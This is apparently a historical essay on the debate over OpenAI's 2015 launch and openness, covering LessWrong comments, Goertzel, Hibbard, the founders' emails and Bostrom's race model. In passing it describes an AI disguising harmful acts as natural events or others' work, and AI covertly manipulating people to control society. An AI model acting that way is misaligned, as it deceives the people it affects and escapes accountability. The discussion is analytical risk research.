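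Other members doubted that the nuclear example was reassuring. One replied that hundreds of millions of people still lived within reach of missiles ready to launch, and that the nuclear case was easier anyway, since governments agree that a nuclear explosion is very serious and expect punishment if they cause one. Another member explained why the threat of punishment might not work with AI. The victims of a nuclear bomb may not know who dropped it, but they will know that somebody bombed them. An AI could look for ways to achieve its owner's goals while making the result seem like a natural event or somebody else's work, in which case there would be no one to punish. This is a good argument against relying on deterrence. Altman's prediction that the good AIs would stop the occasional bad actor has a similar weakness, because they would first have to notice that someone had acted.

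The most unusual worry in the thread was that the founders might never find out if they were mistaken. One member wrote that other researchers can judge work in mathematics or physics fairly easily, but in AI safety "you can fund people working on the wrong things for years and never know." The member argued that no experiment would show Musk and Altman that a belief about safety was false. They would eventually have to let people with sounder views take charge, but "they can't tell who those people are." The same member feared that AI safety would become a political issue like global warming, after seeing people with no expertise give strong opinions about it on another forum.

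The difficulty was real in 2015, when there were no systems on which to test most ideas about controlling a superintelligence. But it affected everyone in the debate. The member admitted that it was crippling MIRI too, and then maintained that only the opinions of experts matter, without explaining how an outsider could identify the experts in a subject where nobody can check the results. (Someone else asked which of the founders' answers had not been well thought out. The thread contains no direct reply.)

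Some members also expressed irritation with rich men. One proposed the term "billionaire arrogance" for the belief of rich people that their wealth proves they are clever, when it mostly proves they were lucky. Another thought wealth was better evidence of determination, but agreed that billionaires trust their opinions too much outside their own fields, and that other people listen to them more.

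### Why others were hopeful

One member made the fullest case for optimism, doubting that OpenAI would speed up AI very much. If the field was short of talented researchers and already had plenty of money, the member argued, another $1 billion would mostly pay the same people to work somewhere else. The only acceleration would come from "connectedness and openness," as researchers shared more of what they knew. Some of those connections might be with MIRI, and alignment research could then gain on the rest of the field.

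Some facts supported the premise, such as the research director's move from Google and the slow spending that The Kurzweil Library had reported. A different commenter noted that $1 billion was unremarkable in Silicon Valley, where Mark Zuckerberg had paid $22 billion for a company with 70 employees and Apple had $200 billion in the bank. But the optimist had in effect conceded much to the top commenter, who expected free publication to speed up AI. The optimist's argument held only if the ties with MIRI were strong enough to outweigh the effect of openness on everyone else, and the only public evidence of those ties was Soares's post, which another member had linked.

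The optimist also believed that OpenAI's founders were "deeply invested" in avoiding an AI arms race, and that this could justify some acceleration in the short run. The comment compared e^x with 2+x. If x stands for time, 2+x describes a field that gets a head start and then advances steadily, while e^x describes one in which each advance makes the next come faster, as might happen in a race. The steady field starts ahead, at 2 against 1, but the racing field catches up when x is about 1.15, and when x is 4 it leads by about 55 to 6. A small push now would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented a race. But the formula isn't evidence that OpenAI would prevent one, and a new competitor for Google could just as well have started one.

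Other members thought OpenAI made sense as an organization. One described MIRI as more of a think tank than a research laboratory, with work so abstract that outsiders struggled to measure it. Several AI safety think tanks already existed, so a group that did practical research would fill a gap, and a new organization would give its founders more control over hiring. The member who worried about false beliefs also saw advantages in OpenAI avoiding safety research in its first years. By "just building AIs instead," the laboratory would produce solid results that kept it alive and attracted the best researchers, which was "half the battle." This is a sensible account of how institutions survive, but the strategy depends on the laboratory turning to safety later, when much of its staff would have joined to build AI.

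Some of the defence depended on how fast AI would improve. LessWrong members often called a hard takeoff a "foom." One wrote that anyone who didn't consider a foom the most likely outcome should probably prefer many weakly superhuman AIs to a single one, and called doubt about a foom "common and not unreasonable." Another noted that the founders' view was consistent with that of Robin Hanson, an economist who had long argued with Yudkowsky that AI would advance gradually and in many places at once. A third summed up the plan by saying that OpenAI would "oppose Skynet by giving everyone a Jarvis," referring to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films and the helpful assistant in Iron Man.

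In another argument, a member allowed that a hard takeoff might happen but suggested that preparing for one is so "terrifically difficult" that it may not be worth trying, so people should do whatever works best if progress is slow. The member called this the best argument for OpenAI's course they could think of, but did not endorse it. The argument would be sound if open release made no difference in a hard takeoff. But if wide access to the technology makes a hard takeoff more dangerous, as Slate Star Codex argued a few days later, then choosing open release for its benefits under slow progress would increase that danger.

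In a long comment, one user treated the talk of openness partly as diplomacy. The user thought people would see any AI project with $1 billion and such famous backers as a grab for power unless it promised to share. The user also thought that pressing the founders to put safety first, or to take on someone from LessWrong's own circles, would have made the coalition harder to assemble. This was speculation about motives, and the launch post contained the word "safely," so the founders evidently thought their backers could tolerate some mention of safety.

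The same author then considered what a world of many AIs would be like. If someone fully solved the problem of giving AIs human values, having many of them would be much like running one program on many computers. If the solution was only partial, people would have to choose between two dangers. A single, almost perfect superintelligence might make its remaining mistakes permanent. Many AIs might each do what was best for itself and all end up worse off. The author hoped that research on cooperation between programs would solve much of the second problem, but worried that nobody could compare the two dangers without bias, because the choice looked so much like the political split between left and right.

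An objector replied that cooperation among the AIs wouldn't help people if all of them were unfriendly. The author agreed, but was imagining tens of thousands of people whose AIs each pursued some part of what humans value, and thought this might turn out about as well as a single imperfect AI. By the end of that reply, the author admitted being confused about what would count as an incomplete solution.

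A defender of open source argued that openness would let many people inspect the work. The defender also thought OpenAI would probably use a permissive software licence, which would not oblige it to publish everything if that seemed unwise in twenty years. The licence was a guess, but OpenAI had promised only to encourage publication. The defender saw this freedom to stop sharing as a safeguard, though it could have worried someone who trusted OpenAI less.

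### Whether to give more to MIRI

The launch immediately raised a question about money for some members. One had heard Altman talk so much about AI safety in the previous two or three months that they had been sure he was arranging to fund MIRI, and they wondered why he had started his own nonprofit instead. The member then reasoned that the two organizations had different goals, since MIRI wanted strong AI to be safe and OpenAI wanted to bring it about sooner.

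Another member asked whether OpenAI had raised the "discount rate" on gifts to MIRI, meaning how much more a gift was worth now than later. The person who answered was "not sure" and described two cases. If MIRI and OpenAI did the same things, a gift to MIRI would be worth much less, because OpenAI would already have paid for the most useful projects. But if OpenAI sped up AI without much thought for safety, MIRI's work would become more urgent, and it would be "more important than ever" to give a lot of money quickly.

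Judging by the launch post, the second case was closer to the truth, though Soares's prediction of new alignment research partly supported the first. Either way, greater urgency makes a gift worth more only if the recipient can turn it into useful work. If talented people were scarcer than money in AI generally, they may have been even scarcer in MIRI's small part of the field. Someone else argued that donors had a reason to wait if human-level AI was more than 30 years away, because the field would probably go through another "AI winter," when funding dries up and money saved earlier would be valuable.

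The member who had compared open release to handing out bioweapons wrote, "My quarterly donation to MIRI increased by 5% of my income," evidently because they thought OpenAI had made things more dangerous. That is a much bigger change than raising the donation by 5 percent. If the figure refers to each quarter's income, someone who earned $60,000 a year would be giving an extra $750 every three months. No other comment in the thread reports a change in behaviour.

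*MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015), posted on LessWrong two days before the launch, asked for donations and offered donors several funding targets to choose between. A worried commenter found it ironic that MIRI was "getting some 10s and 20s" while a large sum went to a laboratory that had not yet earned the commenter's confidence. The fundraiser's final result was better than the comment suggests. The figures in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News* work out at about $2,000 per donor, though a few large gifts could account for much of that average. The figures don't show whether OpenAI's launch helped or hurt the fundraiser.

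In an apparently separate exchange on LessWrong, members asked what it meant that very rich people had accepted Yudkowsky's arguments while MIRI still needed funds. One listed some unflattering possibilities, including that MIRI was making a mistake that made its work useless. The donors might also have wanted to avoid being publicly associated with MIRI, or to run their own organization. Another member took the situation as a sign that MIRI did not let donors set its research agenda, whereas Musk wanted an active role at OpenAI and could use its software in Tesla's driverless cars. This member would have liked MIRI to have direct competitors, because a comparison would show which of its ideas were essential and which were local habits. One person said OpenAI was such a competitor, but another thought it would become less of one the more Musk influenced it.

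### How far the thread speaks for the community

The commenters were unsure of their views. The one who made the fullest optimistic case concluded that OpenAI "could actually be really good, it's just too early to tell," and the top commenter settled on "might be counterproductive." Another member wrote only that the variance of outcomes over the next few decades "just went way up," meaning that very good and very bad futures had both become more likely. This doubt was reasonable, since OpenAI had published one post and done no research. It also makes the count of stances less informative, because many commenters on opposite sides were only leaning that way.

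The thread was also small. *HN Time Capsule*, a page on Andrej Karpathy's website that revisits old front pages of the technology forum Hacker News, lists 1,107 points and 376 comments for OpenAI's announcement on launch day. Even LessWrong users discussed other subjects more that month. A 9 December post about the site's future has 313 comments, and a poorly rated post on the cost of immortality has 115. Alexander's essay has only three comments on LessWrong, although it scored about as many points as Baughn's link.

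The people who commented within days of the launch were also not a random sample of LessWrong readers, still less of the wider AI-risk community. Those who worked at MIRI or hoped to work with OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet, and readers with no strong opinion had little reason to write. So the thread doesn't show that most of the community was worried. Judging by the thread, though, LessWrong members were probably already familiar with the case against open release when Alexander set it out for a larger audience.

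## Replies in favour of open release: Goertzel, Hibbard and OpenAI's founders

In *Should AI Be Open?*, which he published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander warned that AI might improve too fast for people to test it and might be hard to control. A careless developer could then run a published design before a more careful developer had made it safe. He thought this danger far outweighed that of a company keeping AI to itself. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied publicly three months later. OpenAI's founders had discussed the essay privately much sooner. Ben Goertzel, who had argued for open development before OpenAI existed, praised the new laboratory without mentioning Alexander, but did not explain his reasons at length until March 2016.

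### Goertzel's welcome and his reasons

In 2008 Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. In *OpenAI*, a post on his website subtitled "quick thoughts," he called the laboratory a "Very Good Thing" overall and marvelled at "a BILLION freakin' dollars" for open-source AI. The post is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it within a few weeks of the launch. He said that people kept asking for his opinion, that these were some of his first thoughts, and that new links about OpenAI were appearing frequently. He also described its research as "typical 2015 style deep learning." He didn't mention Alexander's essay, which might mean that he wrote before 17 December, but he had decided not to link to current articles anyway.

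Goertzel was glad that the founders regarded open-sourcing advanced AI as the best practical way to make it safe. He hadn't always agreed with Musk about AI safety, but thought Musk was right this time. He didn't argue for that view in his post, but referred readers to an article he had written with Joel Pitt a few years earlier and to a recent essay criticizing Bostrom, who he thought favoured secretive, closed and heavily regulated development.

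Goertzel's main reservation was that OpenAI's first plans and its board of advisers leaned strongly towards deep learning. He expected deep learning to produce useful things in the short term, such as open-source computer vision tools as good as commercial ones. He guessed that OpenAI would move staff and money to other approaches, such as his own project OpenCog, if they showed exciting results. He admitted that OpenCog was hard to use and had no great demonstrations yet, but he thought OpenAI would be a "very plausible source" of resources once it did. He therefore stood to gain from OpenAI's success, and was open about it.

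Goertzel (2016) gave the longer defence in *Transparent AGI*, a blog post of 20 March. He, Hibbard and several colleagues had recently published an article and a petition calling for transparent AI, and commenters had objected that giving the public AGI designs and code was dangerous. Goertzel conceded that a particular AGI might be safer with a small group than with everybody, depending on how good the group was, how many malicious or irresponsible people were around, how much computing the system needed, and whether outsiders would start a fight over being shut out. But he thought the objection treated the AGI as already built, when the choice between open and closed development would also affect what kind of AGI people built.

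He expected open development to produce a more robust and beneficial system, because a more varied group would work on it and no company's commercial goals would distract them from some of the risks. Companies had been better than open-source projects at polishing user interfaces, but open-source projects were good at deeply technical software such as operating systems, which he thought AGI resembled more. He said a small elite group could still copy the public code and perfect its own version. That also weakens his case, because Alexander's careless developer could copy the same code and use it without perfecting it.

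Goertzel then compared three ways things could go wrong. A nasty group might get hold of an AGI, a well-meaning group might make a mistake with one, or a group with narrow commercial or military goals might do so. He accepted that openness seems to make the first more likely, but argued that it makes the other two less likely. Whether openness reduces the overall risk depends on probabilities he didn't estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that under closed development nasty groups bring a 5 percent chance of disaster and everyone else brings 30 percent. If openness raises the first figure to 20 percent, it must cut the second to below 15 percent to make the world safer. Goertzel suggested that a decision tree might help to sort out the possibilities. He argued that his opponents had no "knockout argument" for secrecy, and he didn't claim to have one for openness.

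Goertzel also conceded that if AGI depends on a fairly small and simple design, so that anyone who "knows the trick" leaps ahead, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. He thought AGI was more likely to be a large mixture of components that people improved over years. A diverse community could contribute a lot to such a system, and no company could hide it for long, because employees change jobs. In his essay, Alexander leaned towards the simple design. He guessed that researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as smart as a cow, and that much of the remaining progress would come from making the system bigger. OpenAI's later systems were based on deep learning, which Goertzel had hoped OpenAI would look beyond. This counts somewhat against the mixture he expected, although those systems also took years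 of work by large teams.

Goertzel denied that a short published design would be enough to build AGI, and he thought openness would help with the control problem. He didn't rebut Alexander's point that careless people would get whatever anyone published. He also didn't argue separately against a hard takeoff, though his account of years of gradual improvement assumes there won't be one.

In answer to a different complaint, that big companies would buy out any small group that got ahead, he listed OpenAI's founders among the people no company could buy, because they were already rich. (Microsoft nevertheless now holds a large stake in the business.)

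### Hibbard on who could run the code

Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander's essay by name in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 March. He believed that the first human-level AI would need computing power available to only a few institutions. If so, most people who downloaded its code could not run it.

Hibbard used the same claim to argue against a hard takeoff. The winner of the race to human-level AI would already have enormous computing resources and be using them fairly efficiently, so neither the resources nor the efficiency could then increase explosively. He also cited Matt Mahoney's point that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing. An AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, and that takes time.

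He also had an argument from biology. Among mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, he wrote, the "network diameter" stays at about 2.6. This is roughly the number of connections a signal must cross to get from one neuron to another. To keep that number constant in a bigger brain, each neuron needs more connections. In a simple random network where each neuron has k connections, a signal that crosses d of them can reach about k^d neurons, so k must grow in proportion to n^(1/d) as the number of neurons, n, grows. With d at 2.6, a brain with ten times as many neurons needs about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, or 24 times as many in total. (Hibbard gave the constant and the trend; the calculation is a rough illustration of them.)

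Alexander had suggested that getting from human intelligence to superintelligence might only require simulating ten times as many neurons. Hibbard's argument implies that this would take 24 times as many connections. That might not prevent a hard takeoff, because a developer with enough computing power for those connections would still reach superintelligence. Hibbard said his argument depended on mammal brains being a good model for how intelligence works.

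He conceded that open source might help "Dr. Amoral," Alexander's name for the careless developer, build an AI in secret. But he thought governments could detect such a system by the computing resources it used and its interactions with the world, and that other AIs would be good at finding it. He thought governments would then stop it if public support for transparency was strong enough.

The claim about computing addresses the fear that anyone could run published code, but Alexander's argument doesn't depend on that fear. His Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and "sticks them in his supercomputer," so he already owns the hardware and lacks only the design. Alexander also wrote that several teams led by Dr. Amorals were rushing forward, and these could well be among Hibbard's small number of institutions. If ten institutions have enough computing, open release lets the most careless of the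 ten set the pace, instead of the most careless person in the world. That is an improvement, perhaps a large one, but it doesn't give a careful developer time to make the design safe.

Detection is similarly limited because it is aimed at people who hide what they are doing, and a careless developer may see nothing to hide. A company could openly run published code without having tested it properly. Hibbard's proposal would stop that company only if the public objected to haste as well as secrecy.

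Much of Hibbard's article is about the danger that Alexander considered minor. Hibbard didn't expect slow progress to produce many AIs of roughly equal strength. He thought the first human-level systems would be few because they would be expensive, and that the money they earned would buy more intelligence, which would earn more money. He disagreed on this with Altman, who had defended openness by predicting that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor.

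Hibbard most feared that the owners of these few AIs would use them to manipulate people. Many internet services were free because other clients paid to persuade their users to buy products or support politicians. He thought a future AI could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, which would ultimately let it control society. Alexander had trusted governments to regulate anyone who exploited people with AI. Hibbard replied that AI's complexity made it ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it.

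He proposed making secret, large-scale AI projects unacceptable to the public. He compared them to Volkswagen's emissions software, which did not do what the company claimed, while trade-secret protection kept outsiders from finding out. He wanted people to be as outraged by secret AI as the owners of those cars had been by the software, and he wanted the best developers to refuse to work on it. He also asked how anyone could know that "Dr. Good," Alexander's careful developer, was good if he worked in secret.

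Hibbard denied two of Alexander's premises, that a hard takeoff is a serious possibility and that concentrated power is a minor danger by comparison. He said almost nothing about the control problem. He explained how the public might get AI developers to have good intentions, but not how the developers would get a powerful AI to carry them out.

Hibbard's case is also stronger for letting the public inspect large projects than for giving everyone their code. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had pointed this out on 15 March, the day before he published the article. Hibbard (2016) had asked an online group for publicity in *Getting the word out about the petition*, and she replied that she supported transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. But she thought it would be unsafe to publish the code of an advanced AI for anyone to use, particularly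 if the code had bugs and people without training ran it. She added that OpenAI seemed to agree, citing Karpathy's remark in an interview that it was not obliged to share everything. Hibbard thanked her the next day and posted a link to a response.

In *Clopen AI*, an essay of 3 August, Krakovna (2016) listed Alexander's essay and "a response to the latter" among the year's contributions to the debate. She didn't name the response, but it was probably Hibbard's article, which answers Alexander directly and has the same date as the reply he posted for her. She allowed for Hibbard's point about hardware but still considered it extremely unsafe to release all the code for an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might then be difficult to shut down. She suggested publishing the code that specifies an AI's objective and withholding the code that optimizes for it.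 This would let the public check much of what Hibbard wanted it to check without giving Dr. Amoral a working system.

### The founders' emails about Alexander's essay

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders by 2 January 2016, sixteen days after he published it. That morning Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a SpaceX rocket and then criticizing the interviews in which he, Altman and others had praised open source. The sender warned that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious points, said there were other important considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

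The sender was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI masked his name when it released the emails in March 2024, as a copy saved the next day by the GitHub user sdan (2024) shows. The name is still missing from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but it appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), a newsletter issue that reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's lawsuit. Hassabis ran a competitor, so he may have had other reasons to want OpenAI to stop advertising its openness, but that doesn't affect whether his warning was correct.

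Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within six minutes. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later and began by summarizing Alexander's argument. If there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, OpenAI's publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever didn't dispute this, though he didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. Like Hibbard later, he assumed that the dangerous developer would need a great deal of computing power, but he didn't present this as reassuring.

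He then wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied only "Yup" five minutes later, which doesn't show how fully he agreed with each point, but he objected to none of them. The published exchange includes no reply to Hassabis.

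OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, as evidence that Musk had understood its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. OpenAI ended the quotation in the main text of its post just before the remark about recruitment, but included the remark in the fuller emails released with the post, which sdan copied.

The founders had sounded different in public. In the December interview with Levy, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and promised, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Three weeks later Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote in his email that it was fine to withhold the science. This was at most a partial reversal, since the launch post had limited distribution to what was "possible safely." Altman and Musk had also defended openness as a protection against misuse,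 while Sutskever mentioned only recruitment. He may have had other reasons that he saw no need to repeat in a short email to colleagues.

Sutskever accepted Alexander's premises, at least for the sake of argument, but rejected the assumption that OpenAI would keep publishing everything. Alexander had ended his essay hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Sutskever's email shows an intention to withhold some results, but he didn't explain who would decide or how they would know that AI was close. In a hard takeoff, they might not know in time. And if Alexander was right that the principles behind a cow-level AI are most of what anyone needs, OpenAI could already have published them while openness was helping it hire, and couldn't take them back.

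## The Future of Humanity Institute's analysis of openness and racing

No one at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is known to have commented publicly on OpenAI in December 2015. Its director, Nick Bostrom, had written the book on superintelligence that Altman praised on his blog, so his opinion would have carried weight with OpenAI's founders and their critics. In a 2016 paper on openness and in interviews that year, he said that publishing AI research would probably do good in the near term but could be dangerous in the last stages before superintelligence. He attached conditions to nearly everything he said about the long term.

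Two days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, posted *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* to a mailing list. One job was to work on the control problem, and FHI would consider people with a strong background in machine learning or mathematics who had never worked on AI safety, as long as they were willing to switch to it. Another was to study the economic and strategic effects of AI. OpenAI, which had far more money, was about to compete for some of the same people. MIRI's first newsletter after the launch, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, mentioned these jobs and a new FHI paper on learning the preferences of inconsistent agents. The newsletter's item on OpenAI included no comment from FHI.

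FHI's public silence about OpenAI's launch is not evidence that its staff approved or disapproved. FHI had accepted part of Musk's research money that year, which would have been a reason for tact, but academics often don't comment on press announcements, and the staff may have discussed OpenAI in private.

### Bostrom's paper

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asked whether more openness would make the long-term effects of AI better or worse. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. FHI released the paper as a technical report in 2016, and the journal Global Policy published it in 2017. In the first version, Bostrom (2016) thanked Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind for comments and discussion, but none of OpenAI's founders. Hassabis led a competing laboratory and had complained to Musk in January about OpenAI's praise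 of open source, though this doesn't show that DeepMind influenced Bostrom's conclusions.

Bostrom named OpenAI only twice, and neither praised nor criticized it either time. The first mention is in a passage about how much AI developers already shared. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and all four companies had released machine learning software for anyone to use. The "recently announced" OpenAI, he added, "even has openness explicitly built into its brand identity." He was remarking on OpenAI's name and didn't say how much more than Google it would actually share. The second time, he quoted Musk's argument for wide access as an example of the hope that openness will prevent a monopoly.

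He also distinguished several kinds of openness that people in the debate often lumped together. A developer can be open, to a greater or lesser degree, about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, what its systems can do, or its goals and governance. He pointed out that even the most open laboratory could go further by leaving webcams and microphones on so that outsiders could listen to its meetings. When he used "openness" alone, he meant releasing all relevant code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, which was more than OpenAI had promised.

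Bostrom considered almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term. Software costs very little to copy, so free software lets more people benefit from what researchers already know. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. He also expected faster progress in AI to do more good than harm for some time, and gave the example of self-driving vehicles, which could eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million deaths a year on the world's roads. He made exceptions for the code for some applications, such as autonomous weapons, but noted that most deep learning research was too general for anyone to release only the harmless part.

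He was less sure about the medium term. If a law or custom forces every company to share its discoveries, companies may earn less from research and do less of it. A single laboratory that shares out of altruism, which is roughly OpenAI's situation, leaves others free to profit from their own discoveries, so he thought its openness would more plausibly speed up AI. But he also cited an economic model in which a charitable laboratory drives out so much commercial research that progress slows.

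He also gave a selfish reason for openness. Talented young researchers want to publish because publications build their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people. Sutskever had given the same reason in his email of January 2016.

### Why sharing could make a race more dangerous

For the long term, Bostrom considered both the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who control a very powerful AI to use it for the common good. Musk's argument for wide access was about the political problem, while most of OpenAI's critics were thinking about the control problem.

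Bostrom saw a reason for the worry on LessWrong that OpenAI would speed up AI more than it sped up work on the control problem. He argued that safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so more openness in general would help them less than it helped everyone else. But he thought the effect was fairly weak, since a bit more openness would only modestly change the speed of AI progress. He was more concerned about how far ahead the leading developer would be.

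If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom gave the example of safety controls that take six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could finish them and still be ahead, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead, perhaps to someone careless like Slate Star Codex's Dr. Amoral. The same happens if the controls make the AI worse at its job, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without controls, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

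Alexander's argument was most persuasive to people who expected a hard takeoff. Bostrom's argument requires only that safety measures slow development or reduce performance, and that a developer that falls behind loses much of its influence over what happens next. A hard takeoff would make the second condition more likely, but so could other things, such as a large commercial or military advantage for whoever is first.

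### The race model of 2013

Bostrom had helped to express this reasoning mathematically two years before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

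A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by d. The paper briefly states the result for this case but leaves out the steps, which are easy to fill in. Both teams begin with full precautions. The runner-up can take first place by cutting its safety by slightly more than d. The leader responds by cutting its own safety a little, the runner-up cuts again, and so on.

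At some point the leader's safety is s. If the runner-up now accepts second place, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go down to a safety of about s − d, and winning at that level would be worth about s − d. It therefore keeps racing as long as

s − d > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > d/e.

Once s has fallen to d/e, the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a more dangerous AI of its own, so it stops cutting safety, and so does the leader. The leader's safety ends up at d/e, or at 1 if d is greater than e, because in that case the runner-up never wanted to race.

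With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and so a 20 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. (The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a lead of 0.1 is one that a rival can wipe out by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions.)

Publication reduces d, the leader's lead, because it helps the teams behind to catch up. With enmity, e, at 0.5, a leader that publishes so much that its lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 makes a disaster four times as likely. But a promise to share the benefits of AI, if rivals believe it, reduces e, since they lose less by coming second. If e also falls to a quarter of its value, 0.125, the safety level is 0.1/0.125, or 0.8, the same as before the leader published. These figures are only illustrative, and the paper could not have been about OpenAI, but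 they show why the model alone isn't grounds for condemning the laboratory. OpenAI's founders promised both to encourage publication and to benefit everyone, and in the model the first raises the risk while the second lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues even included "sharing technologies or discoveries" in a list of ways to reduce enmity, along with joint projects and common aims.

The paper avoids a complication by giving every team the same enmity. In its derivation, only the runner-up's enmity affects where the race stops, so OpenAI's promise to share could persuade a rival not to cut corners only if OpenAI were in the lead. If it were second, the result would depend on how much it minded the leader's success. Altman's May 2015 email to Musk about Google suggests that he minded at least somewhat.

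Bostrom thought Google's laboratory was in front. In Business Insider's *Nick Bostrom*, an article from some time after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, a reporter asked him who was leading the race, and he immediately named DeepMind. He called it, as far as he knew, the biggest group working specifically on general intelligence. (Ben Hoffman later argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had become a close competitor to DeepMind, and so had made DeepMind more dangerous.)

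The model can also estimate what happens when another team joins. If capabilities are public and µ is at least as large as e, the overall chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

With µ = 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, two teams have a 42 percent chance of causing a disaster and three teams have a 53 percent chance. If the third team's arrival halves enmity to 0.25, the risk falls to 32 percent, lower than with two teams. If its arrival raises enmity to 0.75, the risk is 67 percent. Yudkowsky's later complaint that the launch had damaged a spirit of cooperation amounts to a claim that OpenAI raised both the number of teams (n) and e. Someone who thought OpenAI had made AI developers friendlier to one another could use the same formula to defend it. The model can't settle this because nobody had a way to measure e.

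The model's assumptions are also very different from real AI development. Only one team wins, and nothing the others do afterward matters, so the model excludes the "many, many AIs" that Altman expected to restrain one another. All the teams choose their precautions in a single contest, without governments, negotiations or public opinion. More safety always reduces speed at a fixed rate, so the model cannot represent a published safety technique that developers could adopt without slowing down. It draws each team's capability independently, although publication would make capabilities rise together.

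Even the assumption that capabilities are public did not fit 2015. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be, so they were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. In that case, each team in the model chooses a safety level of µ/(en), again with a limit of 1. No team knows of a lead to protect, but more teams and more enmity still make a disaster more likely. The formula with d better suits the end of a race, when the teams can see how close they are.

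### Monopoly, and Altman's many AIs

Bostrom accepted Musk's point that openness makes a monopoly less likely. If many developers are at a similar stage, it is harder for one of them to keep all the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom saw this as an advantage of openness, but he wasn't sure who would gain from it.

If sharing leaves computing power as the main advantage, then governments, large companies and rich people will have most of the influence, roughly as they do now. If the last missing piece is an idea, openness helps small groups, because they no longer have to discover everything else themselves. Bostrom gave a simple model of this in a note. To put numbers in it, suppose a researcher working alone has a 10 percent chance of finding a given idea within a few years. Ten researchers working together then have a 65 percent chance. If a powerful AI needs five such ideas and everyone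 keeps their work secret, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If other people have published four of them, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the fifth. Openness could therefore make a small group more likely to take control of the future, the outcome Musk wanted openness to prevent.

Bostrom also worried about a world without any monopoly. Some future technology might be much cheaper to attack with than to defend against, such as a microorganism that anybody could engineer inexpensively and nobody could afford to keep out. If many independent groups had it, one of them would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. A member of LessWrong had made a similar argument, but Bostrom went on to conclude that the world might need what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton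 can be a dictatorship or a system in which many people share in the decisions, so he could oppose a takeover by a small group and still want somebody to be able to stop the microorganism. He thought openness made either kind of singleton less likely.

Altman had hoped that many AIs would protect people from accidents as well as malice. Bostrom called this "quite problematic," because several AIs may keep one another in balance without doing humans any good, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. He added that developers who can all use the same openly released code will tend to build similar systems, so if there is a flaw in the controls, all the systems may have it. Many AIs would then fail in the same way, whereas Altman's argument depends on some of them working properly when others go wrong.

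Bostrom tried to construct a better version of the argument. In it, AIs from different developers might have different goals and compete for human customers as companies do, with none strong enough to take over. But companies behave tolerably because a state makes them obey the law, and he doubted that the balance would last without one. He compared the situation instead to 17th-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities hoping they had chosen the winning side.

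### Present people or all future generations

The answer depends largely on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, as he thought it might, many people would die before they could benefit from it with every year of delay.

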